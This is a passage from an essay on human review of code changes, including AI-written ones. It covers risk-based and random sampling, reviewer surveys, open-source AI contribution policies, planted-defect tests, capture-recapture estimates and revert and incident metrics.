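Suppose the shop receives 1,000 changes a month, ten of them harmful, and its developers have time for 100 careful reviews. They catch 65 percent of the harmful changes they read carefully, but only 30 percent if they hurry through all 1,000. Suppose also that the risk model works as well as the one in Meta's example.

| What people review | Harmful changes they see | Harmful changes they catch | What gets through |
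|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000, in a hurry | 10 | 3.0 | faults that take time to understand |
| the 100 with the highest risk scores | 6 | 3.9 | harmful changes that look routine, and some that reviewers misread |
| 100 at random | 1 | 0.65 | almost everything |

As with permission prompts, the result depends on how much better people review when they have less to read. If hurried reviewers caught more than 39 percent, reviewing everything would work best.

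Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many harmful changes the other rules let through, though it is a poor way to stop them. The shop could reserve ten of its 100 reviews for randomly chosen changes that would otherwise skip human review. These reviews would also cover changes whose authors had learned to stay just below the risk limit.

If reviewers find nothing harmful in 300 sampled changes, the true rate of harmful changes could still be about 1 percent, or nine of the 900 changes that skip review each month. Reviewers also miss some harmful faults, a problem that *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) addresses. If they find a harmful fault in 2 percent of the sample but catch only 65 percent of such faults, the true rate is about 3 percent.

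### What do reviewers want before they start?

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming that the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds.

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
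| new tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

For the riskiest changes, most respondents wanted an explanation whether a person or an AI wrote the change. AI authorship made the most difference for reorganised code, where the reviewer has to trust a claim that nothing else changed. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller than the differences in their answers, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

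Before starting a review, two-thirds of respondents wanted the automated checks to pass, and 57 percent wanted a clear description. The most common reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request were a vague description (65 percent), a very large change that nobody had split up (51 percent) and missing tests (51 percent).

These are sensible ways to protect reviewers' time, but they favor changes that are easy to review, which may not be safe. The shop's timeout change, for example, is small, clearly described and passes its checks. Some respondents suggested rules that address risk more directly. A third of the 171 usable suggestions were to require evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration, and 15 percent were to send risky changes to someone responsible for the affected area.

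Respondents considered stricter treatment fair when a contributor had left the explaining and checking to the reviewer, rather than simply because an AI had written the code. One said such contributors were treating the reviewer "as a human debugger". Before reviewing a newcomer's submission that they suspected was careless AI output, 56 percent would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Only 13 percent would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output. Respondents gave much more weight to how a newcomer responded to feedback than to an impressive GitHub profile.

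### Can a project insist on a person who understands the change?

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular open-source repositories, and 74 percent of those policies required human oversight. A later, larger study, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, covered 281 policies. Of these, 83 percent allowed or encouraged AI-written code and 15 percent banned it. Two-thirds expected a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining the code, and 43 percent made the human contributor accountable for it.

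Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined the reasons behind such policies in 209 projects, chosen for variety, not as a representative sample. Among the 42 that banned AI, the most common reason was the burden on maintainers. They analysed the reasons for regulating AI in 34 projects, and all 34 required contributors to understand what they submitted. Maintainers need this because they may have to ask for a correction next week or find out next year why the code works as it does.

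A project can easily require a person's name on each change. Some projects ask contributors to sign a statement that they have the right to submit the code. An autonomous agent can submit a change that no particular person directed, so Robles and German suggest that projects either require a human to accept responsibility for the change or reject it.

It is much harder to enforce a requirement that contributors understand their changes. A maintainer can ask the contributor to explain the change, but an AI can write the answer. This may be one reason 28 percent of the policies in Hora and colleagues' study forbid AI in discussions, even though most allow it in code. Maintainers can't reliably detect when someone breaks that rule either. Nearly half of the policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but even an honest disclosure doesn't show that they understand the change.

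Projects punish visible carelessness. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half involved closing pull requests with little or no review, and another fifth involved banning people. Some projects have begun to ask for evidence instead, which is easier to check. One described its new policy as "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work". *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Chen and colleagues, found more disclosure and fuller discussion in projects with explicit policies, but this may be because careful projects are more likely to write policies. Neither study measured how often maintainers enforce their rules.

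These policies rarely sort changes by risk. DuckDB's was the only one of the 209 that explicitly treated bug fixes differently from new features. The game engine Godot's rule on what contributors must disclose treats a change of fewer than 15 lines as trivial unless someone shows otherwise, and the shop's one-line timeout change would fall under that limit.

A company can also enforce understanding by asking the named person to predict, in conversation, what happens if the payment company stalls. It can also make that person responsible for responding when the change fails. Meta's requirement that human authors belong to an on-call team works partly in this way. It gives them a reason to understand a change, though it doesn't prove that they do.

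### Planting known defects

Counting approvals can't show whether review is working. A team that approves everything unread has the same complete coverage and fast reviews as a team that carefully reads excellent changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that even the direction of a trend can depend on how researchers count. Speed figures also need careful reading. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

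A direct test is to put known defects in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. Suppose they find 13 of 20. The detection rate is 65 percent, but with only 20 defects this is a rough estimate. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that would fit the result:

```
p = 13/20 = 0.65     n = 20     z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

     p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1-p)/n + z²/4n² )
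     ----------------------------------------
                   1 + z²/n

   = (0.746 ± 0.230) / 1.192
   = 0.43 to 0.82
```

The reviewers may therefore catch from 43 to 82 percent of such defects. If they find 16 of 20 after a training course, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If they had caught 65 of 100, the range would narrow to 55 to 74 percent.

The formula assumes that each defect is a separate test with the same chance of detection. If one tired reviewer handled half of them, the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. The result applies to real work only if the planted defects resemble real ones and reviewers behave as they normally do. An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Reviewers would also score 13 out of 20 if they caught all 12 planted naming mistakes but only one of eight faults that appear under heavy load. The team should also count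 how many correct changes reviewers reject.

Airport security offers a precedent. Software can add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener it was a test. This measures how well screeners spot weapons during ordinary work and gives them immediate feedback. It also makes weapons appear more often, which should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

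A planted defect stays in the code after the test, unlike a fake weapon shown on a screen. If the reviewer approves it, something else has to stop it from running. The team could add the change's digest to the deployment system's blocklist and keep coding agents from copying the faulty code in the meantime. The planted change needs a plausible author, description and test results, or reviewers will recognise it. Once reviewers know that tests occur, they might dismiss a real attack as another test. Each test also takes time from real reviews.

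Planting defects means deceiving colleagues, which can damage trust. In April 2021, a maintainer of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had earlier sent the project deliberately faulty patches, without permission, to test its review. The researchers later withdrew their paper. A company should tell reviewers that tests will happen, though not when, and explain each one promptly afterwards. It should publish results for the team rather than for individuals, because reviewers who expect a low score to affect their pay have a reason to reject anything unusual.

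Replaying old changes outside the live queue avoids most of these problems, though reviewers then know it is an exercise. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments that did this with documents. Professionals inspected four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 real defects that the researchers had put back.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

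A team can also estimate missed defects without planting any. The method, called capture-recapture, originally estimated the size of animal populations, according to El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*. Suppose reviewers A and B examine the same large change separately. A finds 12 defects, B finds ten, and six are on both lists:

```
found by at least one   12 + 10 - 6 = 16
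estimated total         12 × 10 / 6 = 20
estimated missed        20 - 16     =  4
```

B found six of A's 12 defects, or half. If B finds half of all the defects, B's ten imply a total of 20.

The uncertainty is again large. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count markets, works through a version suited to small numbers. For the two reviewers, that version gives an estimated total of 19.4, with a 95 percent interval of about 14 to 25. They have already found 16, so they may have missed from none to nine.

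The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every defect is equally easy to find, and that every finding is real and correctly matched. It allows one reviewer to be better than the other. These invented cases show what happens when an assumption fails:

| What went wrong | A, B, both | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12, 10, 6 | 20 | 20 |
| ten more defects are invisible in the diff | 12, 10, 6 | 20 | 30 |
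| both reviewers started from the same AI comments | 12, 10, 9 | 13 | 20 |
| A looked only for security problems and B for slow code | 12, 10, 2 | 60 | 20 |
| two of B's findings were false alarms | 12, 10, 6 | 20 | 16 |

Defects that neither reviewer can see are the most worrying because they don't show up in the numbers. If neither reviewer knows about the shop's connection limit, both will miss the outage and the estimate will not include it. Two AI reviewers that share blind spots would have the same problem.

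In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared several versions of the method and recommended one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Few teams can spare four people for every change, but a team could occasionally do so for an important one.

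### Counting reverts and incidents

A team wants fewer failures, so it should also count how often changes are reverted and how often they cause incidents. Adams and colleagues report that changes RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This is encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that are predicted to be safe, so their rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing. The rates also cover all 535,290 changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge itself.

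When Meta raised one risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but they give no earlier incident rates for comparison. Experts who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though that is hard to know afterwards.

Both measures have gaps. A team may revert a sound change as a precaution, or repair a bad one without recording an incident. When several changes go live together, the team may blame the wrong one. A security hole can also go unnoticed for years.

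The fairest comparison would be to send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to people anyway, and see which half causes fewer incidents. Meta has enough changes to do this, but a small team does not. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident and human review halved that rate, the team would need about 94,000 changes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 changes a month, that would take almost eight years.
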